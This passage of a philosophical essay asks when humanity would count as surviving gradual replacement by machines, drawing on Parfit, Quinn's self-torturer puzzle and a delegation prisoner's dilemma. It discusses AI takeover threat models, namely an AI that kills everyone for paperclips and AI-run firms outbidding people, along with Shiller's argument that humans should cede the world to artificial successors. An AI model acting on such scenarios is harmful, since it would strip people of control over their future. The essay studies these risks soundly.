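Mogensen suggests a possible way around this, which is to let the definition of "human" depend on why someone cares about human survival. A person who wants to conserve something valuable that already exists will look for physical and mental similarity to present people, and so exclude radically alien descendants. Another person may care mainly that good values govern the future. Since our own values are probably mistaken in various ways, that person shouldn't object to alien descendants if they "become alien for the right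 reasons". Mogensen proposes that such a person could count descendants as human if each transition from us to them could be ratified, especially where values change.

Two populations could then be identical at stage 100 and yet only one be human, because its people changed their values after open argument, while a company altered the other population's values to sell more products. This criterion could even produce a fairly sharp boundary, at the first change that nobody could reasonably approve. But a gradual process might contain no such change. Like Brennan's 28 generations, the people in the series could approve every step toward a result that people at stage 0 would have rejected.

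### Successors that lack something

A series can also go wrong because of what the last stage lacks. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack something they ought to have. Torres's example is an AI system that kills everyone to make paperclips. This is terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI is itself a successor. It is also normative extinction if a successor ought to care about more than paperclips.

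Consciousness is the attribute people most often have in mind. Torres asks readers to imagine a world exactly like ours, with the same concerts and conversations, except that nobody in it feels anything. Many people would say that such a world, like Bostrom's society of outsourced modules, has no value. Consciousness might also provide a sharp boundary, if at every moment there either is or isn't something it feels like to be a given creature. But if the people of the series gradually replaced their brains with artificial parts and consciousness disappeared at stage 73, they would go on behaving as before and reporting that they felt fine, so nobody would know it had disappeared.

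If successors ought to run their own lives, delegation alone could cause normative extinction, even with billions of healthy, unaltered people still going to work. Normative extinction is therefore one of the few ideas here that covers a loss of human influence, though "extinction" is an odd word for it. It also depends on who decides which attributes successors ought to have. By the standards of a medieval Christian who thought that people ought above all to have faith, much of Europe is already normatively extinct.

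Torres uses these distinctions to criticize transhumanists and like-minded thinkers, who in Torres's view care about final and normative extinction but not about terminal extinction. The criticism is fair to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who cheerfully expected machines to replace the human race. It is less clearly fair to Ord, whom Torres also quotes, because Ord writes about people "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", which is different from being replaced. In the 101-stage series, *Homo sapiens* can disappear without anyone dying early or any family ending.

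### Combining the criteria

| Criterion | What matters in the series | Boundary | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | Biological traits | Blurred | A new species that continues our culture |
| Descent | Ancestry only | None unless the line splits | A child with a fully designed genome |
| Rational animal | Whether reason and a living body remain | None while they do | Glog |
| Intelligence or moral agency | Mental traits | None while they last | Machines that replace everyone |
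| Bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Traits directly, positions and decisions indirectly | Blurred | Thirty years of misery, then recovery |
| Living organism | Bodily traits | Blurred | Artificial bodies with intact minds |
| Mind like ours | Mental traits | Sharp if someone picks a percentage | A conscious AI that kills everyone else |
| Members' desires | Whatever members care about | Moves as desires change | Desires that drift |
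| Ratifiable steps | How values change | Possible at one bad step | A long chain of acceptable steps |
| No normative extinction | Whatever successors ought to have | Depends on the attribute | The medieval Christian |

No single criterion is both sharp and plausible, but combining several need not add their vagueness together. Suppose that one criterion has borderline cases from stage 20 to stage 40 and another from stage 30 to stage 70. If humanity has to satisfy both to survive, the combination has borderline cases only from stage 20 to stage 40, because the first criterion clearly fails from stage 41. If satisfying either is enough, the borderline range is from stage 30 to stage 70. As long as each criterion only becomes harder to satisfy over time, neither way of combining them produces a borderline range longer than the longest one among the original criteria.

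Weighing criteria against each other requires the kind of single scale that caused trouble for degrees of truth. For example, a population might keep 80% of today's bodily traits but only 20% of today's mental traits. If bodily traits have a weight of 70% and mental traits 30%, the population scores 62%. With the weights reversed, it scores 38%. If being human requires a score of at least 50%, these people are human under the first weighting but not the second, and nothing about them determines which weighting is right. Unless bodies and minds changed at exactly the same rate, a weighted definition would add a new source of vagueness to those it inherits from the individual criteria.

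The larger difficulty is that the criteria conflict. Depending on which one a person accepts, humanity ends partway through the series or never ends, and this disagreement covers far more stages than the grey zone of any single criterion might. Mogensen observes that the choice matters less over short periods, because the sooner humanity ended on any definition, the more likely it is that *Homo sapiens* would end too. That is reassuring about bodies, which change slowly, but positions and decisions could pass to machines within decades. Under most of these criteria, humanity would count as having survived however far that went.

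## Whether the loss can matter if there is no boundary

Derek Parfit's theory of survival, which Weir used against the transhumanists, gives a reason to think the loss of humanity could be regrettable even if humanity has no definite last stage and so no generation ever lost it. Parfit argued that a person's survival has no sharp boundary either. He thought people should care about certain relations between their earlier and later selves, and these relations can weaken by degrees.

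### Three spectra

Parfit started from a story by Bernard Williams in which a surgeon is about to operate on you while you are awake and in pain. During the operation he will wipe your memories, then give you Napoleon's memories, and finally Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give you a reason to stop dreading the pain. So it seems you would still be the one who felt it, however much your mind had changed.

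Parfit turned the story into a range of cases, the Psychological Spectrum. In the first case, the surgeon flips no switches. Each extra switch replaces a few of your memories with Napoleon's or makes your character slightly more like his, and in the last case nothing of your mind remains. If no single switch could end your life, you survive even the last case, which suggests that keeping your brain and body is enough for you to survive.

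In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace some percentage of your cells with exact duplicates. At the far end, they destroy your whole body and build a replica from new matter. If no extra percentage point could end your life, you survive even full replacement, which suggests that keeping your mind is enough for survival.

The Combined Spectrum changes both body and mind at once. Scientists have a record of every cell in the actress Greta Garbo's body at age thirty. The more of your cells they replace with cells like hers, the more the person who wakes up looks, thinks and remembers like Garbo. At the far end, they destroy you and build a copy of her.

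You clearly don't survive at the far end of the spectrum, where none of your cells or memories remain, so you can't survive in every case. There could be a sharp borderline, where replacing a few more cells makes the difference between life and death, but no experiment could find it. Somewhere along the spectrum people would start to wake up believing that they weren't you, but that belief doesn't settle who they are. Parfit preferred to say that in the middle cases "Will it be me?" is an empty question. On his view, there is only one outcome, which you could describe either way, and if you knew which cells and memories would remain, you would know everything about it.

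He compared this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name, the same rules and some of the same members. If no rule covers revivals, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even if all the facts about it are known.

The evidence suggests that minds depend on brains and can change bit by bit. People who believe in souls can avoid the sorites problem by supposing that an indivisible soul carries a person's memories and character. Replacing brain cells might then do little until the soul departed, when the whole personality would vanish at once, so the boundary would be sharp and easy to find.

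Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of lecture notes, raises an objection based on Williams's work. Suppose it is indeterminate whether you are the person who wakes up in a white room. Then it is also indeterminate whether you see the room, which seems impossible. A defender of Parfit can reply that somebody definitely sees the room, and the only open question is whether to call that person you. This is hard to accept about yourself, especially if the person in the room is in agony. It is much easier to accept about humanity, because every experience at stage 50 belongs to some particular being and is just as definite even if there is no answer to whether that being is human.

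### From nations to humanity

Parfit holds a form of reductionism, on which a person's survival consists in more particular facts about bodies and minds. Most people already think this way about nations. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives the example of the Norman Conquest, which weakened the continuity of England's people and political system. It may be unclear whether the same nation survived, but someone who knew exactly what had changed would have nothing left to find out. Parfit (1982) lists the relevant continuities as demographic, territorial, cultural and political.

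The argument carries over to humanity in steps, some of which Parfit did not take himself:

1. Parfit: a nation's survival just consists in continuities such as those of its people, territory and culture.
2. Parfit: these continuities come in degrees, so "Is it still the same nation?" can be an empty question.
3. Parfit: a person's survival just consists in physical and psychological continuities, so "Is it still me?" can be empty too.
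4. Parfit: what matters in a person's survival is these relations, not identity itself.
5. Extension: humanity's survival just consists in relations between populations, such as descent, shared traits and inherited institutions.
6. Extension: these relations also come in degrees, so "Is it still humanity?" can be empty in the middle of the 101-stage series.
7. Extension: what matters in humanity's survival is these relations, so it can matter how much of them is left even when the question is empty.

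Step 5 is the most important of the extensions. Finneron-Burns remarks that "humanity" almost seems to name a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. A reductionist can partly agree, since a nation isn't the same thing as its citizens, though it couldn't exist without them. Oderberg and other essentialists would reject the step, because they think being human means having a rational nature, which doesn't come in degrees. Step 7 doesn't follow from step 4, because someone could agree with Parfit about persons and still think that belonging to the human species matters in itself.

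The analogy with the Combined Spectrum is weakest at the far end. The cases in the spectrum are alternative operations on one person, and nothing links you to the copy of Garbo. But the stages of the human series follow one another, and the people of each stage raise and teach the next. So although you can't survive every case in the Combined Spectrum, someone can still hold that humanity survives at every stage of the series.

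A more recent argument takes reductionism further. It uses the philosopher Theodore Sider's idea that a question lacks substance if its answer depends on which of several meanings a word has and none of those meanings fits nature better than the others. "Same person" could have a meaning so strict that losing a few cells would end a person, or so loose that a person could survive losing half of them. If stricter meanings fit nature better, the strictest would fit best, and nobody could survive any change. But if no meaning fits better than the others, the question of whether a person persists always lacks substance, even from one day to the next.

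By extension, "Has humanity survived?" would be an empty question at stage 1 as well as stage 50. That would make it a poor guide to what people should regret, but it wouldn't change what happens at any stage. If children could no longer feel affection for their parents, the parents would have lost something however we define "human".

### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit distinguished two relations involved in survival. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. Parfit counted connectedness from one day to the next as strong if a person had at least half the direct links that nearly everyone has over a day. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. You may remember nothing of a particular day twenty years ago, but you remembered some of it the next day, and some of that next day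 on the day after, and so on until now.

In the 101-stage series, let the similarity between stages *m* and *n* be 1 − |*m* − *n*|/100. Two stages are strongly connected if their similarity is at least 0.5. Because two populations could be alike by coincidence, similarity here also represents the causal links between stages.

| Stages compared | Similarity | Strongly connected? | Joined by a chain? |
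|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| 0 and 50 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 0 and 51 | 0.49 | no | yes |
| 50 and 100 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 0 and 100 | 0 | no | yes |

Stage 0 is strongly connected with stage 50, and stage 50 with stage 100, so a chain of two links joins stage 0 to stage 100, although they have nothing in common. If continuity is the only test, stage 100 is therefore as good a survivor of stage 0 as stage 1 is. Raising the threshold for strong connection lengthens the chain, to ten links at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, but doesn't break it until the threshold exceeds 0.99.

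The case for continuity is that cultures have always changed gradually. English speakers today couldn't follow a conversation from before the Norman Conquest and would share few beliefs with the people having it. Yet hardly anyone mourns this, because each generation learned the language from its parents and altered it a little. Someone who valued only similarity to the present would want to stop such changes now, and would have little reason to object if the people of 1066 had wanted the same.

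In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher extends the idea of carrying on to machines, arguing that creating artificial offspring with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make people's lives more meaningful. One reason concerns the "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after one's own death. This reason depends on similarity as well as continuity, because the lives that continue must be human-like.

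Parfit rejected the view that only continuity matters. Suppose that in two days you will remember only tomorrow's experiences. A chain of memory would still join you to your past, but most people would be horrified to lose every memory of their lives so far. People could also stop loving everyone they now love without any break in continuity. In the human series, friendship, grief and music could fade by one percentage point at each stage without breaking the chain. Parfit concluded that connectedness and continuity both matter, and knew of no argument that either matters more.

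Some losses of connectedness are welcome, though. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of untidiness, laziness, a fear of flying, a nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be less connected to his past and better off. He therefore suggests that the value of one's relation to a future person depends both on how connected the two are and on whether that person's features are good.

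A stage's similarity to humans today does not determine how much of value has been lost. Suppose that each stage removes one of 100 human traits, of which 40 are worth keeping and 60, such as cruelty and susceptibility to cancer, are not. If the bad traits are removed first, stage 60 has lost nothing of value, although its similarity to today is only 0.4. Removing the good traits first would eliminate everything of value by stage 40, when the similarity is still 0.6.

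The loss can matter without a boundary. What people value can disappear a little at a time, and they can ask how much of it is left at each stage without deciding whether anyone living then is human. They will disagree about which traits are worth keeping, but no definition of "human" would settle that disagreement.

By stage 100, perhaps nobody misses what has been lost. Parfit quotes Proust on the dread of losing one's friends and the worse dread of no longer minding. Parfit's own example is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will give it away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. At his request, she promises never to consent, even if he begs her. In middle age, he has lost his ideals and begs her to let him revoke it. She may think that she made her promise to the young man she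 married, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it.

By extension, people today could ask trustees to keep certain decisions in human hands, and the trustees might feel bound even if later generations told them to stop. But Parfit also thinks it plausible that people who make a promise can bind only their present selves, so the later generations could reply that they never promised anything.

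### Small differences and large losses

If a parliament chose a last human stage by law, it would be hard to believe that most of the future's value disappeared at that point. Parfit said that an arbitrary line between survival and death can't justify any claim about what matters, and the same is true of a line drawn by law.

Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, examines how far puzzles about value resemble the heap. In one puzzle, each step slightly lowers everyone's quality of life and adds a great many people. Each step looks like an improvement, yet the series ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called the claim that this last population is better than the first the Repugnant Conclusion. Pummer argues that it is too easy a response to treat the puzzle as just another heap argument and reject a step without worrying much about which one.

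Whether some sand is a heap can be just a matter of whether there are enough grains. In a borderline case, "heap" and "not a heap" describe the same outcome, so people may draw the line wherever they like. But whether one population is better than another isn't just a matter of whether the drop in quality of life is small enough. "Better" and "not better" describe different possibilities, so choosing a cutoff doesn't solve the puzzle. Consciousness may also be all or nothing, even as an anaesthetic slowly takes effect.

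Pummer's other objection concerns "hypersensitivity", in which a slight difference of one sort makes, by itself, a radical difference of another. For example, it would be very strange if someone deserved hell instead of heaven because of one extra mild obscenity. Many ordinary thresholds are not like this. A feather can tip a balanced scale and start a row of dominoes falling, but the large effect comes from all the dominoes. A person who turns eighteen gains the right to vote because of a law, not just because of one more day of life.

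Saying that the location of the jump is indeterminate doesn't help. Suppose that a hundred worlds have the same natural facts, but 99 are very good and one isn't good at all. This would be no more believable if it were unsettled which world is the exception.

Pummer doesn't discuss extinction, but these points apply to the claim that extinction is uniquely bad, meaning far worse than any change that humanity survives. Suppose that a stage with humanity is worth 100, a stage without it is worth 0, and the last human stage is 61. Value then falls from 100 to 0 between stages 61 and 62, which have a similarity of 0.99. A supervaluationist might allow the boundary to fall at stage 30, 50 or 70, but value would still drop by 100 in a single step in each case.

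Sudden extinction doesn't raise this problem. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the less deadly war, because the survivors could rebuild and the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years. Even if humanity's future depended on a single fertile couple, their survival would matter as the feather does, because of everything that followed from it. But at stage 62 of the series there are still living beings, almost exactly like those at stage 61, and they too will have descendants.

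People who think extinction is uniquely bad could therefore say that it is bad because of what it destroys. A slow transition would then be bad to the extent that it destroyed the same things. If each stage lost 1 point of value, the whole series would lose 100, even without a sudden drop. Alternatively, they could look for something that matters in itself and ends all at once. Consciousness is the best candidate, but it might last to stage 100.

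### Better successors

A transition could also lose everything distinctively human and still produce a better world. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with all the morally relevant qualities of natural ones, including consciousness. They could also leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can fulfil. The argument then runs:

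1. It is wrong to gain a little at a far greater cost to future generations, for example by overheating the planet, even if the choice also affects who will exist.
2. There is no good reason to treat benefits differently from harms here, so people should also greatly improve the lives of future generations when it costs them comparatively little.
3. Artificial beings could live much better lives than humans, and would use resources more efficiently.
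4. So humans should arrange their own extinction and leave the resources to artificial successors.

In support of step 2, Shiller points out that most policies with large effects on the future do both good and harm. If only the harm counted, people might have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

Shiller recommends a slow transition without force or suicide, and leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely the decent thing to do. Each generation could be smaller than the last, or people could have artificial children instead of biological ones, and these children would keep the last humans company. But the argument supports such a transition only if the successors are conscious and live well, and an unplanned transition wouldn't guarantee either. The AI-run businesses that Kulveit and colleagues describe would outbid people for resources whether or not any conscious being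 enjoyed the results.

One objection to replacing humans with artificial beings is that human imperfections give life depth, since an achievement means little if failure was impossible. Shiller replies that artificial beings could have imperfections too. A more serious objection is that people who care about humanity's future for its own sake would lose a great deal. Shiller grants that people are attached to their species, but doesn't think the attachment has a strong justification.

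In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argued that favouring human beings needs no further justification and is not like racism. "She's a human being" can be a complete reason for helping someone, whereas racists usually have to back up "he's white" with false claims about other people. Williams imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without humans. He thought that if a human agreed with them on grounds of impartiality, the only question left would be which side that person was on.

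The appeal to loyalty is strong when the newcomers are clearly outsiders, so it applies more easily to substitution than to enhancement. If everyone's children are slightly altered, there are no outsiders, and loyalty to one's own gives parents a reason to favour the altered children. Loyalty might entitle humans to go on existing and to keep enough land and energy to live well, but it is harder to see how it could entitle them to everything.

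Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that people should maximize the number of happy lives. On that view, a slow transition would be an improvement if the successors were at least as happy as humans and there were more of them. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for the happiness it contains, so the fitting response is to sustain it. Mogensen connects this view with the idea that people have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist. For example, someone who cherishes an old church may refuse to swap it for a slightly finer new one.

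Frick's second reason lets people oppose extinction while still accepting the view, which many find intuitive, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick discusses an objection from the philosopher John Broome, who calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out harms. If adding a billion happy people is neutral, then adding them while making everyone else poorer might not make the world worse either. In a slow transition, the arrival of happy successors could cancel out the loss of humanity in the same way, so anyone who accepts both neutrality and humanity's final value needs an answer to Broome.

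On this view, conserving humanity allows for change, as conserving a language allows for new words, but it requires some likeness to the original. Connectedness therefore matters as well as continuity. Slow change could be acceptable for a long time, but a transition all the way to stage 100 would not be. As Finneron-Burns notes, Frick gives no positive account of what humanity's survival consists in, so the view doesn't identify a stage at which the change would have gone too far. It can still give people a reason to act, just as the last speakers of a language can try to keep it alive without being able to name the year in which it would count as dead.

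## How reasonable steps can lead to an outcome nobody wants

People can agree that an outcome would be terrible and still have a good reason to take each step towards it. The best-known example, from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), involves only one person, who knows all the relevant facts.

### The self-torturer

A woman agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one setting, for which she gets $10,000, or leave it where it is. She can never turn it down again. Before each choice she may try out other settings for free. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but settings that are far apart feel very different, and the highest ones are agonising. The puzzle then runs:

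1. She prefers each setting to the one before, because it feels the same and she is $10,000 richer.
2. She prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million.
3. If she follows the first preference every week, she reaches setting 1,000 after about 19 years.
4. She would then gladly return all the money to switch the device off, but she can't.

Each of her preferences looks sensible, but together they form a circle, which the standard theory of rational choice forbids. The dieter's temptation to eat another chocolate has the same structure, and so does White's temptation to buy a doughnut on the way to the train, described in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015).

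Clearly, she should turn the dial a few times and then stop. It is harder to explain why she should stop at any particular setting when she prefers the next one, or what her mistake is if she never stops. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) adds a variant in which the self-torturer has amnesia. She thinks an accidental injury causes her pain, and she has no reason to expect another offer. She seems reasonable each time she accepts, but she ends up in the same agony. So the original self-torturer's mistake must have something to do with knowing that each choice belongs to a series.

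### The dial and the 101 stages

Each step of the 101-stage series can bring a gain like the $10,000, such as a longer life or a cheaper public service, while the loss in any one decade is only a percentage point of traits, positions or decisions. People at stage 0 might therefore prefer each stage to the one before and still prefer stage 0 to stage 100. The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) describes similar reasoning about the climate. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagines taking a gas-guzzling car out for fun, which gives some pleasure and normally does no meaningful harm by itself. Another philosopher, Chrisoula Andreou, has compared environmental damage to self-torture.

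The comparison with the series is weaker in other ways. The self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, whereas a generation that hands a few more offices to machines gets the savings and leaves most of the loss to people born centuries later. That may be selfish, but it isn't irrational in the way self-torture is. Later generations are also partly like the man with amnesia. They can read about stage 0 and foresee more steps, but they can't remember stage 0 or try out stage 60 for a week.

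Preferences can change too. The self-torturer still hates pain at setting 1,000, and her regret shows that something went wrong. But people at stage 100 might be content with an outcome that nobody at the start wanted. Regret is more likely if only positions and decisions have changed, because people with unaltered minds may still want the influence they have lost.

People may also notice some of the steps, as a clerk does when a chatbot takes over her job. This difference matters less, because the puzzle works even when people notice the steps. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that most people would accept slightly more pain for a large sum of money, but wouldn't accept a life of agony for any amount.

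The most worrying difference is that the self-torturer can stop at any setting, even though she can't go back, while humans past the point of no return might be unable to do either.

### When should she stop?

Quinn's solution is for the person choosing the settings to make a plan at the start and keep to it. To find a good stopping place, she can compare widely spaced settings, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on, and ignore neighbouring ones. If 300 is better than every earlier setting on this list, but 350 is clearly worse than one of them, she should plan to stop at 300. According to White, Quinn thought a reasonable plan remains binding if she correctly anticipated all the facts when she made it, including her later preferences.

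Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. She feels the same and has more money. Michael Bratman answers that once she abandons her plan, she has little reason to expect to keep to any other, and will slide all the way to the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has an excellent reason to stop before the end, because the end is unbearable. White objects that plans can't explain the mistake of someone who never made one and kept taking the money.

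White's objection is especially serious for the human series because humanity has no plan. Even if people at stage 0 made one, their descendants would probably be free to abandon it under Quinn's condition, since nobody could correctly anticipate what people will want in five hundred years.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution relies on "vague projects", such as writing a book. Finishing a book takes many hours of work, but no particular minute is necessary, so an author can always read one more newspaper article without ruining the project, but an author who always does so never finishes. An author with this project must therefore work enough overall, and may work at a given moment even when reading the paper seems better. The self-torturer has two such projects, making a good deal of money and living relatively free of pain. She may stop at any setting that satisfies both. If she goes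 on to 1,000, her choices as a whole are irrational, even though no single turn of the dial is.

This would explain how humanity could go badly wrong without any generation making a mistake. But the account permits each generation to stop but doesn't require it, and it assumes that someone has a project that lasts through the whole series. White also objects that it doesn't specify when the permission applies. An author with a distant deadline shouldn't stay at a desk near a leaking nuclear plant just because a book takes many hours to write. The self-torturer would still take the money every week under the obvious rule, which is to choose an option that greatly helps one project if the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any other.

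White proposes that she should turn the dial only if that turn could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not she adopted one. She would then compare setting 301 with every earlier setting, including 0, instead of only with setting 300. This is the most useful of these solutions for the human series, because a generation that inherited no plan can still make the comparison. But it makes stage 0 the baseline, and later generations may not accept the values of people at that stage.

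Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, denies that every turn is an improvement. In Elson's precise version of the case, each payment is worth 5 units and the badness of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. The tenth turn is worth taking because it adds about 4.4 units of pain, but the eleventh isn't, because it adds almost 6. The best setting is therefore 10, and from setting 16 onwards the self-torturer is worse off than when she started. A real person's values are vaguer, so any of a range of settings might be the best. The claim that one more turn is always worth it is then a tolerance premise, and it is false. The self-torturer should pick any setting in that range and stop there.

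Tenenbaum and Raffman argued that the puzzle isn't a sorites, because the self-torturer is weighing extra pain against extra money, not looking for the last bearable pain. Pummer notes that Parfit made a similar point about his arguments over the value of populations, in which each step is supposed to be better and not merely no different. Elson replies that "worth $10,000" can have borderline cases just as "bearable" does. This is convincing as long as each step does some harm. Elson admits that if neighbouring settings really feel identical, it is hard to see how refusing the money could be justified, since pain is bad only because of how it feels. The human series largely avoids this difficulty, because losing a vote or a capacity for friendship can be a harm even if nobody feels it.

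Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the best setting to the best level of pollution in economics, beyond which additional pollution does society more harm than good. But Budolfson also describes someone who starts at the best setting and gets a single offer of $10,000 to go one setting higher. Accepting might seem reasonable even if the person knows that the next setting is slightly worse overall, though defenders of the standard theory have to call it a mistake.

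Elson also distinguishes two kinds of desire. A shepherd who wants to finish a cairn by nightfall has no reason to keep piling up stones once it is too late. The self-torturer's desire for less pain never stops giving him a reason to act. People who want only that humanity survive have nothing left to defend once it is clearly gone, but those who want more human influence rather than less have a reason to resist at stage 80 as well as at stage 20.

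In *Choosing Well* (2023), Andreou accepts that rational people can have circular preferences. She adds that people sort options into categories such as "great" and "terrible", and that it is irrational to end up in a lower category than necessary. On this view, people could rule out stage 90 as terrible without knowing where the good stages end. In *Preferences* (2024), Thoma replies that preferences alone can rule out such options if rationality applies to whole series of choices. A suitable rule would exclude option A if some option B is preferred both to A and to everything A is preferred to. Under this rule, setting 10 plausibly excludes setting 1,000.

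Budolfson doubts that anyone could identify the great settings in advance, because nobody knows what it is like to live with so much pain and so much money. He advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best setting, and then stopping. That is sensible for someone who can always stop. But if the best stage for humanity is 20, the point of no return is 40, and people realise only at stage 45 that they have gone too far, it will be too late to follow the advice.

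### Three arguments that look alike

Three kinds of argument about a series of steps are easy to confuse with one another.

| Argument | Its claim about one step | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorites | The step makes no difference to whether humans still exist | A reason to reject the tolerance premise |
| Causal slippery slope | The step makes the next one likelier | Evidence that people can take it and then stop |
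| Collective action problem | Each actor gains by taking the step, but all lose if everyone takes it | An enforceable agreement, or different incentives |

Bratman's prediction that the self-torturer would slide to the end is a causal slippery slope argument. Delegation could create such a slope if a ministry that let machines write its reports soon had no officials who could check them. These arguments need each step to be extremely likely to lead to the next. If that chance is 99% at each step, a series of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of reaching the end. At 95%, the chance is less than 1%.

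The self-torturer has no rivals, and nothing compels her to continue. So even a single world government with no competitors could reach stage 100 by accepting one small bargain after another, despite being able to stop at any time. Conversely, a collective action problem can arise without small steps or vague words. Two firms could ruin each other by replacing their entire staff on the same day.

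### Two firms that can see the end

Suppose two competing firms each expect a profit of 10 if neither hands its decisions to machines. A firm that delegates takes 3 from its rival by working faster. But each firm that delegates also costs *both* firms 2 in the long run, perhaps because fewer people earn enough to buy their products.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A holds back** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 5, B: 11 |
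| **Firm A delegates** | A: 11, B: 5 | A: 6, B: 6 |

If B holds back, A earns 11 by delegating and 10 by holding back. If B delegates, A earns 6 by delegating and 5 by holding back. Whatever B does, A earns more by delegating, and the same is true of B. So both delegate and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Budolfson's *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024) explains that everyone in such a dilemma can have all the relevant information, follow self-interest correctly and still end up worse off by that same standard. Better forecasts therefore wouldn't save the two firms from this outcome. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe can affect even people who fully accept their warning.

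A fine of 2 for delegating would be enough to change the result. If its rival held back, a firm would then earn 9 by delegating and 10 by holding back. If its rival had already delegated, it would earn 4 by delegating and 5 by holding back. Firms that deal with each other for years might also hold back without a fine, each agreeing to do so only if the other does too. But each would have to know what the other was doing, and delegation is hard to see from outside.

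The example assumes that the long-run harm falls on the firms themselves. If it falls on the public instead, both firms may profit from delegating and would have no reason to want an agreement. Only people outside the firms would then have a motive to stop them.

### Drawing a line anyway

Societies often draw sharp lines across gradual differences. In many countries people may vote from the age of 18, although they mature gradually. Testing each person's maturity instead would be expensive and easy to abuse. Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to keep Black citizens from voting. An age limit is easy to check and treats everyone alike. So there can be good reasons to have a line, and to put it somewhere near 18, without any reason to prefer 18 to 18 years and a day. Elson's advice to pick any setting in the best zone has the same justification.

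By the same reasoning, a society could limit machines to 20% of public offices, or set a minimum level of human participation in decisions. The exact number would be partly arbitrary, but having no limit might be much worse.

The obvious objection to an arbitrary limit is that the little-by-little argument also applies to the limit meant to stop it. The University of Reading article observes that the reasons behind a numerical limit are often too vague to rule out a small increase or decrease. If nothing important distinguishes 20% from 21%, a government can move the limit to 21%, and its successor can use the same argument to move it to 22%.

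The history of the voting age is fairly reassuring. Britain lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1969, and Austria from 18 to 16 in 2007. Both changes were large enough for people to argue about. Nobody campaigns to lower the voting age by a day, but hardly anyone would profit from that, whereas someone would save money each time a machine took over another office. Speed limits may be a closer comparison. Driving at 51 km/h is barely more dangerous than driving at 50, and many drivers treat the limit as approximate. Where the police overlook small excesses, the limit in practice is higher than the posted one.

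One reply is to leave a margin. If serious harm begins somewhere around stage 40, a line at stage 20 could move many times before it failed. Another is to make the line harder to move, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority. Suppose that once a decade someone proposes moving the line by one stage. If half of these proposals pass, a margin of 20 stages lasts about 400 years. If one in twenty passes, it lasts about 4,000 years. Five more stages of margin would add only a century in the first case, so making the line harder to move could achieve far more than drawing it earlier.

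A high bar works better if people also judge each proposal by White's method, comparing the new limit with the original situation instead of the current limit. This answers Tenenbaum and Raffman's question about stopping at 26 instead of 25. One extra step may well be harmless, but "it is only one more than now" can't be a sufficient reason, because it would justify every later step too. But no rule is completely secure, since a determined majority may be able to lower the bar.

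It also helps to draw the line early, while people still have the influence to enforce it and the values that made them want it. At that point, though, they would know least about what they were giving up. Elson warns that refusing to take any first step is a poor general policy, since anyone who followed it would never do anything. A line at stage 0 would rule out cures and conveniences that nearly everyone wants. But people can move a line that turns out to be too strict, whereas they may be unable to enforce one drawn after the point of no return.

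## How people perceive slow change

A society can draw a line early only if somebody notices the change early. In the 101-stage series, that means noticing a change of about eight percentage points in a lifetime. Research on shrinking fish stocks, a warming climate and laboratory judgments gives some idea of how well people would notice it.

### The boiling frog

The usual illustration of how slow change goes unnoticed is a false story about a frog that would jump out of boiling water but sits still in cool water that slowly heats up, until it dies. A real frog dropped into boiling water dies instead of jumping out, and a healthy frog in slowly warming surroundings leaves. Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, warmed young bullfrogs by about 0.3°C a minute in a dry metal container whose lid they could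 easily push aside. The fully hydrated frogs all got out, but some of the severely dehydrated ones stayed. In 1869, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tried to escape once its water reached 25°C, while a frog whose brain he had removed stayed. A few later experimenters reported that even intact frogs stayed if the heating was slow enough, but modern biologists reject the story.

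Experiments on frogs prove nothing about people. Still, Goltz's brainless frog, and presumably the dehydrated ones, stayed because they were unable to leave. Their situation is more like trying to resist a change at stage 80, when most human influence has already gone, than like failing to notice it.

### Each generation's normal

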